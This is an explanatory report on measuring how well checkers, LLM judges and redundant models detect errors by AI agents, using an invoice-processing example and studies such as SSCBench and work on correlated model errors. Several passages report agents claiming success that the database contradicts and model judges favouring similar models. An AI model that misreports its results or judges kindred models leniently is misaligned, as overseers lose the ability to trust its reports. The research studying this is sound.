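Small differences between the pass counts may also be chance. Mazumder and Lia reran Llama on the suite without any fix, as a baseline for comparing possible fixes, and it passed 72 scenarios, compared with 77 in the main results. Retrying failed calls raised its passes on timeouts from 3 to 10, probably a real effect because the second call returns the missing answer. Its passes on outdated values went from 4 to 3, and retrying cannot help there because the agent gets no error.

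### A checker that holds the answer key

In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) tested an orchestrator, a program that manages an agent's tool calls. Their program detects signs of failure, infers a likely cause and selects a repair. In the main experiment of 9,000 runs on 100 constructed tasks, no method had any silent failures, including a fixed workflow with no recovery step, because the experiment injected only faults that the program could detect. Under these faults, the success rate was 99.3% with or without the verifier, the component that checks results.

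A separate experiment tested semantic faults, in which a wrong but plausible result replaced a tool's correct one. Without a verifier, 13.2% to 17.6% of runs ended in a silent failure, depending on the method, and all the others succeeded, so none of these methods detected any of the faults that led to a wrong answer. With the verifier, silent failures fell to 0.0%.

The verifier used each task's own success criteria, so it effectively had the correct answers, and its 100% coverage is unsurprising. No company could copy this arrangement, because a company that already had the correct invoice total would not need an agent to extract it. The judge in the catalogue study by Dip and colleagues was more realistic because it did not have the correct count, and it accepted some wrong answers.

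Babu and Agrawal also let a live model choose the tools and write the answers. The orchestrator then detected a failure in 46.7% of runs with the verifier and 20.0% without it, which corresponds to 14 and 6 of 30 runs. These percentages appear to be shares of all runs rather than only the faulted ones, so they don't measure coverage either.

### Whether the agent saw contrary evidence in time

Without an answer key, an agent can catch a false result only if something it sees contradicts that result. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents saw such evidence before they first used the false fact. The agents handled simulated customer requests for a shop and an airline. The researchers injected four kinds of fault into 120 cases, and in each case the agent had at least one legitimate way to see the contrary evidence in time.

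The design reduces the risk of mistaking ordinary variation for the effect of a fault. Each model first had to solve the task without a fault. The researchers then checked whether it relied on the specific false fact they had planted, which an agent is unlikely to produce by chance. The full study had 1,191 faulted runs.

| Injected fault | Contrary evidence seen before first use | Agent relied on the false fact |
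|---|---|---|
| Return date moved to an earlier day | 149 of 149 runs | 149 of 149 |
| Wrong type of payment | 150 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
| Wrong option for an ordered item | 25 of 58 | 47 of 58 |
| Booking change reported as made but not carried out | 57 of 141 | 101 of 141 |

In the first row, all five models used the false return date in every run, even though the same response contained an outbound flight that conflicted with it.

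For the booking change, the agent could learn the truth by looking up the reservation again. In 57 runs it did so before first using the false report, and it relied on the report in only 17 of them. In the other 84 runs, the agent saw the evidence too late (27 runs) or never (57) and relied on the false report every time.

Agents that look things up again may also be more careful in other ways, so He and colleagues warn against reading this comparison as cause and effect. In a more convincing second experiment, they removed a cue to reread the reservation from the interface, and the number of runs in which agents reread it fell from 61 to 18 out of 115. No agent now saw the evidence before first using the false report, and the number of runs that relied on the report rose from 76 to all 115.

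Because the models behaved differently, GPT-5.6-luna saw the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek-v4-pro saw it in time in none of its 30. Switching models could therefore completely change a company's coverage of this fault, even if the tools and their faults stayed the same.

Coverage of this fault also depends on the deadline for detecting it. If detection counts only when the agent never uses the false report, coverage is 28% (40 of 141 runs). In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent no longer endorsed the false report at the end. Counting these as detected raises coverage to 47%, which is reasonable only if a corrected message to the customer can still prevent the harm, for example because the customer has not yet left for the airport.

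### How well automatic judges reconstruct a run

An agent may not rely on a false fact planted in its run, so each run has to be checked. Checking by hand is slow, so He et al. compared several automatic methods with human judgements on 120 faulted runs. Three reviewers labelled the runs independently, and a fourth settled their disagreements. The agent had relied on the false fact in 88 of the runs.

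A program that checked only the format of tool responses flagged none of the 88 runs. A language-model judge that saw the run, the tool descriptions and the rules for the task flagged 56%. When the judge was also given a description of the injected fault and what would contradict it, it flagged 83%. However, it identified the exact step at which the agent first relied on the false fact in only 49% of the 88 runs, so detection latency calculated from its output would often be wrong.

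The judge also often reported that the agent had relied on a fault when the fault was merely present. Of the runs in which a fault was present but did not mislead the agent, the judge gave a verdict on 20 and wrongly reported reliance in 16. It raised false alarms much less often on runs without a fault, in 5 of 32.

Another method, an adapted version of the diagnostic tool AgentRx, found 82% of the cases overall. It found 93% when evidence against the false fact appeared in the run before the fact was first used, 90% when the evidence appeared later, and only 9% when it never appeared. In the last group the judge, like the agent, has no information that contradicts the false fact.

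For the unmade booking changes, the weighted estimator gives the method an expected detection share of about 45%, a little over half of its overall figure. Of the 101 runs in which the agent relied on the false report, the evidence came first in 17, later in 27 and never in 57, so the expected share is (17 × 93% + 27 × 90% + 57 × 9%) / 101. This assumes that the three detection shares, which come from all four fault types together, also hold for this type.

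### Whether injected faults resemble natural ones

Fault injection is fairly well justified for hardware because the physical cause is known, but researchers disagree about which faults to inject. Rubey and colleagues flip two bits because memory corrects single flips, while Huang and colleagues flip one because not every GPU or on-chip memory has full protection. Chai and colleagues argue that flipping bits in weights doesn't capture how the chip executes a model. Their own flips often crashed the program by corrupting memory addresses, which a wrong weight would not do directly. The share of failures that are silent therefore depends partly on where faults are injected.

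Semantic faults have no comparable physical model, so people invent them. Mazumder and Lia adapted 56 of their 120 scenarios from earlier benchmarks, but wrote all 40 data-quality scenarios themselves and advise treating the findings on them as a hypothesis. Their results suggest that the choice of false tool result matters, since agents passed 98% of the scenarios with a fabricated fact but only 50% of those with an outdated value. Babu and Agrawal acknowledge that they wrote both the tasks and the faults, which may unintentionally favour their own recovery method.

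The choice of cases can also bias the result. He and colleagues included only faults that the agent had some way to discover in time, because their question required it. In service, there is no contrary evidence that the agent can find for some false results, so coverage could be lower than in their cases.

Software testing researchers have studied the same problem with mutants, which are small artificial changes to a program's code. In 2014, René Just and colleagues reported that test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults. This supports using mutants to compare test suites, but it does not show that a test suite detects equal shares of mutants and real faults.

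OpenAI's 2024 CriticGPT study made a more direct comparison for language models. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and the researchers trained a model to point out such bugs. They tested it on inserted bugs and on natural ones from ChatGPT's own answers. On the natural bugs, people more often preferred a model's critique to a human reviewer's, but these preferences don't measure how many bugs the model detected. An earlier reviewer had also already found all the natural bugs, so the sample left out unnoticed bugs, which matter most for a coverage estimate.

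The AgentCheck, SSCBench and orchestrator studies, all from 2026, do not compare their injected faults with a sample of natural ones. Their faults also differ from a model's own mistakes. A false tool result comes from outside the model, and a capable model may detect it, but when the model misreads an invoice, the component that made the error is the same one that would have to detect it. Detectors therefore also need to be tested on natural errors.

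The invoice company could compare its checker's coverage of planted and natural errors itself, but its current audit is too small. The checker caught 90% of the planted errors in the example above, which is within the audit's interval of 66% to 92% for natural errors, so the planted errors may be easier to catch or there may be no difference. To estimate natural coverage of about 80% to within 5 points, the company would need a random sample of about 246 natural errors. If 3% of payments contain errors, an auditor would have to examine roughly 8,200 payments to find that many, which would take 273 hours at two minutes each.

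## Error detectors scored against labelled mistakes

When a model misreads an invoice on its own, testers don't know in advance where the mistake is, so a person or a program has to label the wrong outputs afterwards. Researchers can then run a checker on the labelled outputs and count how many of the wrong ones it flags.

### Comparing repeated samples

A model that is unsure of an answer often gives a different one the next time. Semantic entropy, a method that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, uses this to detect errors. A program asks the model the same question several times, and a second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest form of the method, pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, and the entropy is

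H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose the model reads an invoice total ten times. Seven answers are "1,440.00" or "1440 euros", which mean the same thing, and three are "1,200.00". The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. If all ten answers agreed, it would be 0. The checker flags an answer when the entropy exceeds a threshold the developer sets.

The checker needs no reference while it runs, but it cannot catch an error that the model repeats. If the model wrongly reads 1,200.00 on a certain layout every time, the entropy is 0 and the error passes. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only wrong answers that vary arbitrarily. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that Zhou (2026) describes in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, also measures a model's consistency with itself and has the same weakness.

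Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of about 0.79 across 30 combinations of tasks and models. AUROC is the chance that a checker gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Coverage can be computed from the same labelled answers, but only after someone sets a score threshold.

### Checking claims against a source

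A checker can catch a repeated error by comparing the output with the document the model worked from. *LLM Hallucination Detection and Interpretability*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, distinguishes extrinsic hallucinations, where a model misreports information in its input, from intrinsic ones, which come from its own false knowledge or faulty reasoning. Comparing the output with a source is best suited to catching extrinsic hallucinations.

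*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains (extended preprint)* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a checker of this type in HAIMEDA, a system that helps an expert witness write damage reports on medical devices. The checker extracts dates, numbers, identifiers, phrases and whole statements from both the input and the generated chapter. It compares dates, numbers and identifiers by fixed rules, so it accepts 03.11.2024 for 2024-11-03 but flags an identifier that ends in the letter O instead of a zero. For statements, it combines five measures of similarity, such as shared keywords and closeness in meaning, and flags a statement as a possible fabrication if nothing in the input is similar enough. It also runs the comparison in reverse to find details that the chapter leaves out.

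Sigloch and Benzmüller tested each component in 100 runs.

| Content | Fabrications detected | Omissions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Statements | 72% | 65% |

These figures measure coverage of planted errors, which the researchers created by replacing values and inserting plausible false statements. If each run tested one error, the exact 95% intervals are 74% to 90% for the 83% figure and 62% to 81% for the 72% figure.

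This test cannot measure coverage of the model's own errors. The researchers name three typical kinds of false statement: a slightly corrupted identifier in a sentence, a stock phrase the model learned from old reports, and a detail with no basis in the input. Replacing values imitates the first kind well. Inserted statements may be easier to catch than stock phrases, which resemble genuine report text.

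The test material included correct statements, but Sigloch and Benzmüller report no false-alarm rate. They also tested only one threshold for statements, so their results do not show how many more false alarms would come with higher coverage. The expert's final review took twice as long with HAIMEDA, perhaps partly because he had to examine flags. Total working time still fell by 30% in a comparison of three reports written with the system and three without. Detection latency is not a problem, because checking the statements takes 16.6 seconds per chapter and the expert signs the report later.

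### A second model as judge

When no document contains the answer, developers often ask another language model to judge the output. The judge reads the task and the output, or an agent's whole run, and returns a verdict with a confidence level, which the developer can turn into a suspicion score.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested such judges on simulated customer-service agents, using the final state of the database as the reference. If an agent reports a refund and the database contains none, the run has failed. Across five judge models and five prompts, no combination exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even when the judge also had the full task specification. The judges' completion scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the agent ended with phrases that assert success, regardless of the outcome. On a second benchmark, where agents operate apps and write no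 closing message, the best judge reached an AUROC of only 0.54.

The strongest judge had 13% coverage at a flag rate of 10%. Coverage can be computed here because the database identifies failed runs independently of the judge. The database doesn't show whether the agent claimed success, so the study searched the final messages for typical phrases. The search identified 616 false successes and 753 honest failures, and left 361 runs ambiguous. Manual labels matched the search results in 91.5% of 200 clear cases. The coverage figure excludes any false successes among the ambiguous runs.

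A useless judge can also have high coverage. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, asked a model whether each of 660 airline and retail runs had succeeded, and it called 99% of them failures. Since 596 had actually failed, its coverage was at least 98%. But it also flagged more than 50 of the 64 successful runs, and its AUROC was 0.433, no better than guessing.

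Some agent systems include an agent that reviews the work of the others. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, examined whether such reviewers notice security flaws. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, all using GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 valid traces. They set aside patches that did not parse or failed the available tests, then ran a security scanner and a risk-scoring rule on the rest. These flagged 252 patches, of which manual review confirmed 170 as silent failures. In one common type, the agent renamed variables or added a length check but left the dangerous function call in place. Most of the multi-agent cases had an active reviewer, but it rarely flagged the flaw.

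The coverage of the scanner and of the reviewers can't be computed from this study because nobody examined the unflagged patches, of which there were at most 778. If there were 778 and 5% had hidden flaws, the scanner and the scoring rule would have missed 39, and their combined coverage would be 81%. If 20% had hidden flaws, they would have missed 156, and coverage would be 52%.

A silent failure in this study is a flaw that remains in the final patch, so the 170 cases exclude any flaw that a reviewer caught and another agent fixed. The reviewers' coverage may therefore be higher than the sample suggests. The 170 cases also do not give a failure rate for such agents, because Bai and colleagues chose later tasks to explore patterns they had seen in earlier ones.

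### Locating the faulty step

Measuring detection latency in an agent requires identifying the step at which the error occurred. Several benchmarks test models on this. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as naming the earliest step whose error caused the failure, given the transcript of a run that ended in a wrong answer.

Who&When, published in 2025, is the most widely used of these benchmarks. It has 184 runs, each with a human label for the decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif compared the published results with simple rules that always select the same position in every run.

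| Runs | Best result at release | Best later result | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 with automatically generated agent teams | 25% | 52% | 16% (always the first step) |
| 58 with hand-built agent teams | 9% | 29% | 12% (always the last step) |

The later methods clearly beat the simple rules, although 58 runs are too few for a precise comparison. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods on the 126 automatically generated teams. The methods scored between 4.8% and 45.2%, and random guessing scored 11.9%.

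None of these percentages measures diagnostic coverage. As *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes, Who&When contains only failed runs and the method is given this information from the start, so it has no failure to detect and no successful run that could trigger a false alarm. The methods also analyse each run only after it has finished, which is too late for many applications.

TRAIL, another benchmark from 2025, is closer to what a coverage estimate needs because its annotators marked the errors in 148 traces, so a tester can count how many a checker misses. When TRAIL was released, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 11% for identifying both the location and the type of each error. The traces still don't represent any particular company's use. Naagarajan and Streif found more than one marked error in 81.1% of the 143 traces they examined, with an average of about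 four, so the result also depends on whether a tester counts errors or runs.

Newer benchmarks address some of these weaknesses. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduces TraceElephant, which also accepts an answer within a fixed number of steps of the label. According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), giving methods the full trace, including each agent's inputs, improved results on TraceElephant by up to 76.5%. A company that logs only its agents' outputs may therefore be unable to find the faulty step, whichever method it uses.

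*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes labels for the decisive step as costly and often ambiguous. Naagarajan and Streif tested how many failures have a decisive step at all by replaying runs from a customer-service benchmark. After each change the agent made to the database, they checked whether the correct actions could still reach the goal. The decisive step is the first change after which those actions could no longer reach it.

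Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the goal was still reachable, so by convention the label marked the point where it gave up. On one set of retail runs, a rule that always named the last step was therefore right 96% of the time. A detection latency calculated from these labels would measure the time since the agent gave up, even if it had misunderstood the customer ten steps earlier.

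A checker has to work before a run ends to keep it from causing harm, so Zhao and colleagues also tested methods on partial runs. For software-writing agents, the best AUROC averaged over four cut-off points was 0.818, compared with 0.850 for finished runs. For customer-service agents, the figures were 0.645 and 0.665. These scores suggest that warning signs often appear early, but they don't measure detection latency, because AUROC doesn't specify when an alarm would sound.

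### Why AUROC is not coverage

AUROC measures how well a checker ranks outputs, averaged over all possible thresholds. A company has to choose one threshold, and at that threshold two checkers with the same AUROC can differ greatly in coverage.

Two checkers with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of errors at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose checker A gives half of all errors a higher suspicion score than any correct output, and the other half scores distributed like those of correct outputs. Its AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Checker B spreads all errors evenly among the higher-scoring half of correct outputs. An error then outranks the entire lower half and, on average, half of the upper half, so the AUROC is again 0.75. At a threshold that flags 5% of correct outputs, A catches 52.5% of errors and B catches 10%.

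The threshold matters just as much for a single checker. One of Naagarajan and Streif's detectors combines three signals: how far an agent's internal states are from those in successful runs, how far its text is from the text in those runs, and whether a tool reported an error. The detector has an AUROC of 0.859, but its coverage depends on the permitted false-alarm rate. The last two columns show what share of its flags would be correct in service.

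| False-alarm rate | Coverage | Correct flags if 5% of runs fail | Correct flags if 1% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% | 38% | 10% |
| 10% | 63% | 25% | 6% |
| 20% | 71% | 16% | 3% |

The false-alarm rates are rough because the test had only 21 successful runs, so each false alarm adds about 5 percentage points. But the table still shows why Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a detector to rank runs for human review rather than to replace human review. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it would flag about 1,150 of the invoice agent's 9,900 payments, and about 960 of those flagged payments would be correct.

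A different mix of errors also changes both AUROC and coverage. The internal-state signal alone had an AUROC of 0.787 on the 660 runs. When Naagarajan and Streif removed all runs with a tool error and pooled the rest with similar runs from an earlier set, the AUROC fell to 0.624, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.72. The remaining failures are closest to semantic errors, so 0.624 is the relevant figure for those errors. The text-based signal's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different model played the customer.

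A published AUROC can't be converted into diagnostic coverage without a threshold, the false-alarm rate at that threshold, and the share of errors detected for each kind of error that occurs in the application.

### Correcting for mistakes in the labels

Labellers make mistakes, though this section has so far treated their labels as correct. When they audit outputs that passed a checker, their false alarms can outnumber the real errors.

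A labeller's sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that he or she marks as wrong, and the specificity is the share of correct outputs that he or she marks as correct. Let θ be the true share of wrong outputs, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The share r that the labellers report consists of real errors they notice and correct outputs they reject:

r = θ Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

Solving for θ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

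θ = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose the labellers have a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, and report errors in 1.5% of the outputs that passed the checker. The true error rate in those outputs is (0.015 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1), or about 0.53%. Among 10,000 such outputs, about 53 are wrong, and the labellers find about 50 of them. They also reject 1% of the 9,947 correct outputs, or about 99, so about two thirds of the errors they report are false alarms.

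If auditors with these error rates had reported 15 errors among the 1,000 unflagged invoices, the invoice company would estimate 142 missed errors and 63% coverage without the correction, but 50 missed errors and 83% coverage with it. The clerks' mistakes on flagged invoices matter much less because more than half of those invoices really are wrong. With the same error rates, the correction would only raise the number of detected errors from 240 to about 251.

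The corrected figure is very uncertain. The exact 95% interval for 15 errors in 1,000 is 0.84% to 2.46%, which becomes 0 to 1.55% after correction. Coverage could then be anywhere from 62% to 100%, even if the company knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. The corrected share would be 0 if the specificity were 98.5% and 1.06% if it were 99.5%. To measure a specificity near 99% to within half a point, the company would need about 1,500 invoices already known to be correct.

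The auditors' sensitivity may also be lower for these outputs than for others, because the checker removes many of the obvious errors and the rest may be hard for people to notice too. If the auditors catch only half of the remaining errors, the true share is 1.02% instead of 0.53%. The company should measure its auditors' sensitivity on errors that the checker missed. A second, more careful audit of part of the sample usually costs less than the correction, because it settles individual cases and needs no assumptions about error rates.

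### When the answer key is wrong

Benchmarks also contain errors, even when experts wrote the answers. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks that people had already screened for quality. The audit examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. The rate for the other tasks is probably lower, since OpenAI chose tasks where a faulty test was likely. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of the problems.

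Errors in the answer key distort a checker's score as well as a model's. If a key marks 100 answers as wrong but 16 of them are right, a perfect checker flags only the other 84, so its measured coverage is 84%. A worse checker could score higher if it has learned to reject the unusual but correct solutions that the key marks as wrong.

An answer key can also inflate a particular checker's score. For one part of CatchBench, language models helped label the permissions an agent did not need, and a permission counted as unnecessary only if two models agreed. Each of those models would have perfect coverage if it were later scored as a checker, because any error it missed would be left out of the key. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a different model for the comparison. They also found that in one of their six data sources, the needed permission always came first in the list, so a rule that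 used only the order found all 510 unnecessary permissions without a false alarm.

### What each kind of reference misses

Every reference has its own blind spots, so the same checker can have different coverage depending on which one a tester uses.

| Reference | Errors it misses | Correct outputs it may reject |
|---|---|---|
| Executable tests | Anything that no test exercises | Valid solutions that the test's author did not foresee |
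| Final state of a database | Broken rules on the way to the right state | Harmless differences in a record |
| Source documents | Errors in the source itself | True statements that the source does not contain |
| Expert labels | Errors that the expert overlooks | Outputs that differ from the expert's habits |
| Later outcomes | Errors with no visible effect or that nobody reports | Outputs that preceded a bad result with another cause |

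Executable tests are easy to run and return the same result every time, but they can miss errors. All 170 vulnerable patches in the study by Bai and colleagues passed the tests available for them, so using those tests as the reference would label none of the patches as errors. Labels based on database states can also miss errors. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* cites work by Cao and colleagues in which 27% to 78% of the runs that a benchmark counted as successful had broken a procedure, such as by skipping a required policy check. The database state is the wrong reference if the harm comes from the skipped check.

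Checking against a source document works well for an invoice total, but it cannot show that the supplier billed for goods that never arrived. Completeness is also hard to judge from the source alone. Zhou defines a factual error as an output that contradicts authoritative sources or omits facts that a competent expert would consider necessary. A program can compare an output with the source, but an expert has to decide which omissions matter.

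Later outcomes, such as a supplier's complaint or a returned payment, are often the best evidence of actual harm. They arrive after the deadline, so they can be used to estimate coverage but not to prevent the error. Payments that the checker blocked never produce these outcomes, so a company that relies on outcomes alone learns something about missed errors but nothing about false alarms.

For most applications, a combination of references is better than any single one. The invoice company could compare payments with the invoice and the purchase order, then use complaints to find kinds of error that the comparison missed.

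### Tasks on which experts disagree

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that each output is either right or wrong. That is reasonable for an invoice total but less so for a judgement such as how urgent a patient's message is.

People can disagree even about security flaws. In the study by Bai and colleagues, two researchers independently classified 35 flagged patches and disagreed on whether 5 of them were silent failures. Their agreement on the combined verdict and category, adjusted for chance, was 0.71, where 1 is perfect. *RecordRoute* (2026) lists two recent benchmarks, MP-Bench and LongRCA, that deal with ambiguous causes and root causes in long agent runs.

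Suppose two nurses review 100 messages that a model has sorted. They agree that 12 are in the wrong category and disagree about 8 others. A checker flagged 10 of the 12 and 3 of the 8. Its coverage is 83% if only agreed errors count and 65% if one nurse's objection is enough. The higher figure leaves out the disputed messages, which are probably the ones where a checker is most needed.

Reporting both figures is more informative than settling every dispute by majority vote. Clearer instructions resolve some disagreements. For example, when Naagarajan and Streif told a judge that the decisive step in an abandoned task is the point where the agent gave up, the judge's accuracy rose to 85% on one set of airline runs, because it had mostly been applying a different definition. If disagreement persists with a clear definition, the organisation has to decide whose judgement determines what counts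 as a dangerous failure, and should name that person or rule alongside the coverage figure.

### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

Human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to add cheaper labels from a model without inheriting its errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee et al., 2025) applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to a model judge. People label a small set of outputs to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the method widens the final confidence interval to allow for uncertainty in both estimates.

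Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither figure. The judge labels every output, and people label a random sample. The estimate is then

error rate = judge's rate on the outputs without human labels + (human rate − judge's rate) on the sample

Suppose a judge marks 2.0% of the 8,460 unaudited invoices as wrong. In the audited sample of 1,000, it marks 21 as wrong, while the auditor finds 6 errors. The estimated error rate is 2.0% + (0.6% − 2.1%), or 0.5%. On average, the term in parentheses removes the judge's bias, whatever its cause, if the sample is random and the human labels are right.

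The method can still make the estimate less precise. If 5 of the judge's 21 flags are among the auditor's 6 errors, the other 16 are false alarms, and they add enough variation to make the margin of error about 1.8 times as wide as with the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++, also from 2023, avoids this by weighting the judge's labels by how well they match the human ones. Here the weight would be about 0.2, and the combined estimate would be as precise as an audit of about 1,210 invoices instead of 1,000.

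The gain would be much larger with a better judge. If the judge raised only one false alarm in the sample and still caught 5 of the 6 errors, the estimate would be as precise as an audit of about 2,600 invoices. When errors are rare, a judge must raise very few false alarms to save much auditing, and the judges tested on agent runs raised too many. A judge also can't replace the auditor, because the estimate omits any error that both accept, however many invoices the judge reads.

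## Two models checking the same answer: errors they share

Because audits are expensive, the invoice company might have a second model read every invoice. The program pays an invoice if both models report the same total, and otherwise a clerk looks at it. This makes the second model a checker. The company might also use it as the reference by treating every total the models agree on as correct.

Suppose each model misreads 300 of 10,000 invoices. If their errors were unrelated, the second model would be wrong on about 3% of the first model's 300 errors, or 9, and the comparison would catch the other 291, for coverage of 97%. But if both models report the same wrong total on 90 invoices, the comparison catches only 210 errors and coverage is 70%. A company that takes agreement as proof of correctness knows only about the 210 flagged errors, so it calculates coverage of 100%.

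### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Hardware engineers call this kind of problem a common-cause failure. IEC 61508, as quoted in Rausand and Lundteigen's slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, defines it as a failure in which one or more events make two or more separate channels fail at the same time, causing the system to fail. For example, two pressure transmitters on the same line can both fail when that line is plugged.

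The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that have such a common cause. It splits the failure rate into an independent part and a shared part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The earlier calculation for a pair of transmitters used a β of 5%. Designers usually take β from a questionnaire instead of measuring it. According to Govardhan Rao and colleagues, the questionnaire in the 2010 edition of the standard has 37 questions, and the designer adds up the scores for the answers. exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems* gives the standard's range for β as 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment.

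Field data suggest that these values are too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest a β of 15% for process transmitters, compared with 6% in the industry's 2013 handbook. Common-cause events accounted for 32 of the 112 dangerous undetected failures, or about 29%, but the suggested β is lower because an event that disables three transmitters out of ten need not disable both members of a given pair. A β of 15% raises the pair's probability of failure on demand from 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.9 × 10⁻⁵, so the second transmitter makes the measurement about 7 times as dependable instead of 20 times.

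In the invoice example, β is 90/300, or 30%, and the coverage of the comparison is 1 − β.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently, because they share no physical parts. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports new interest in the method, because language models have made extra versions cheap.

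In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already gone through several million.

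Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates.

The counts for individual pairs show that an average is a poor guide to how well a particular checker will perform. Version 25 failed on 97 tests, and version 3, from the other university, failed on 94 of them. Version 3 might therefore have caught as few as 3 of version 25's failures, or more if the two programs gave different wrong results. Version 3 failed on none of the 260 tests that version 24 failed, so it would have caught all of version 24's failures.

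The programmers made some of the same mistakes without copying from each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results at limited precision. More than one checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson traced these faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification.

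They also criticised earlier experiments that counted an output as correct whenever two versions agreed. Those experiments could not have detected an error that both versions shared, and neither can the invoice company's shortcut. Their own experiment covers a single small program, and they concluded only that calculations based on independence can overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the technique is useless.

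### Inputs of unequal difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs written independently can fail together. Let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose versions would fail on input x, and p(x) the share of demands that consist of x. The average failure probability of one version is then P = Σ p(x) θ(x). Two versions drawn at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so

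P(both fail) = Σ p(x) θ(x)² = P² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ) is the variance of θ over the demands. The result equals P², the figure for independent failures, only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose 90% of invoices are easy and 10% have an awkward layout that each model misreads 30% of the time. Each model is then wrong on 3% of all invoices. Both are wrong on 10% × 30% × 30%, or 0.9%. That is 90 invoices in 10,000, ten times the 9 expected if their errors were independent. This happens even though neither model influences the other, because the agent errs only on awkward invoices, which the second model also misreads 30% of the time.

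The theory also shows that adding versions to a voting panel makes a wrong majority more likely on an input that more than half of all versions get wrong.

In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to two versions produced in different ways, each with its own difficulty function. The covariance between these functions replaces the variance, and it can be zero or negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. A designer choosing a checker should therefore look for one that tends to fail on different invoices from the first model.

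### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in the set and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those.

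Models also share errors on tasks other than multiple choice. When 20 models rated how well resumes fit job descriptions, a typical pair's deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, though the researchers note that such ratings are subjective.

These percentages are not values of β. The comparison misses an error only if the second model is also wrong and gives the same wrong answer, so

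β = P(second wrong | first wrong) × P(same answer | both wrong)

Kim and colleagues put the last factor, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, at 60%. If the second model is wrong on half of the agent's errors, β is 30%. The factor could be lower for free-form answers, because there are more ways to be wrong, but invoices also contain tempting wrong answers, such as the subtotal.

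*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examines language models as judges of other models' answers. The researchers measured similarity by how far two models' agreement exceeded what their accuracies alone would produce. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions if their errors were independent. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key, and gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, it was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

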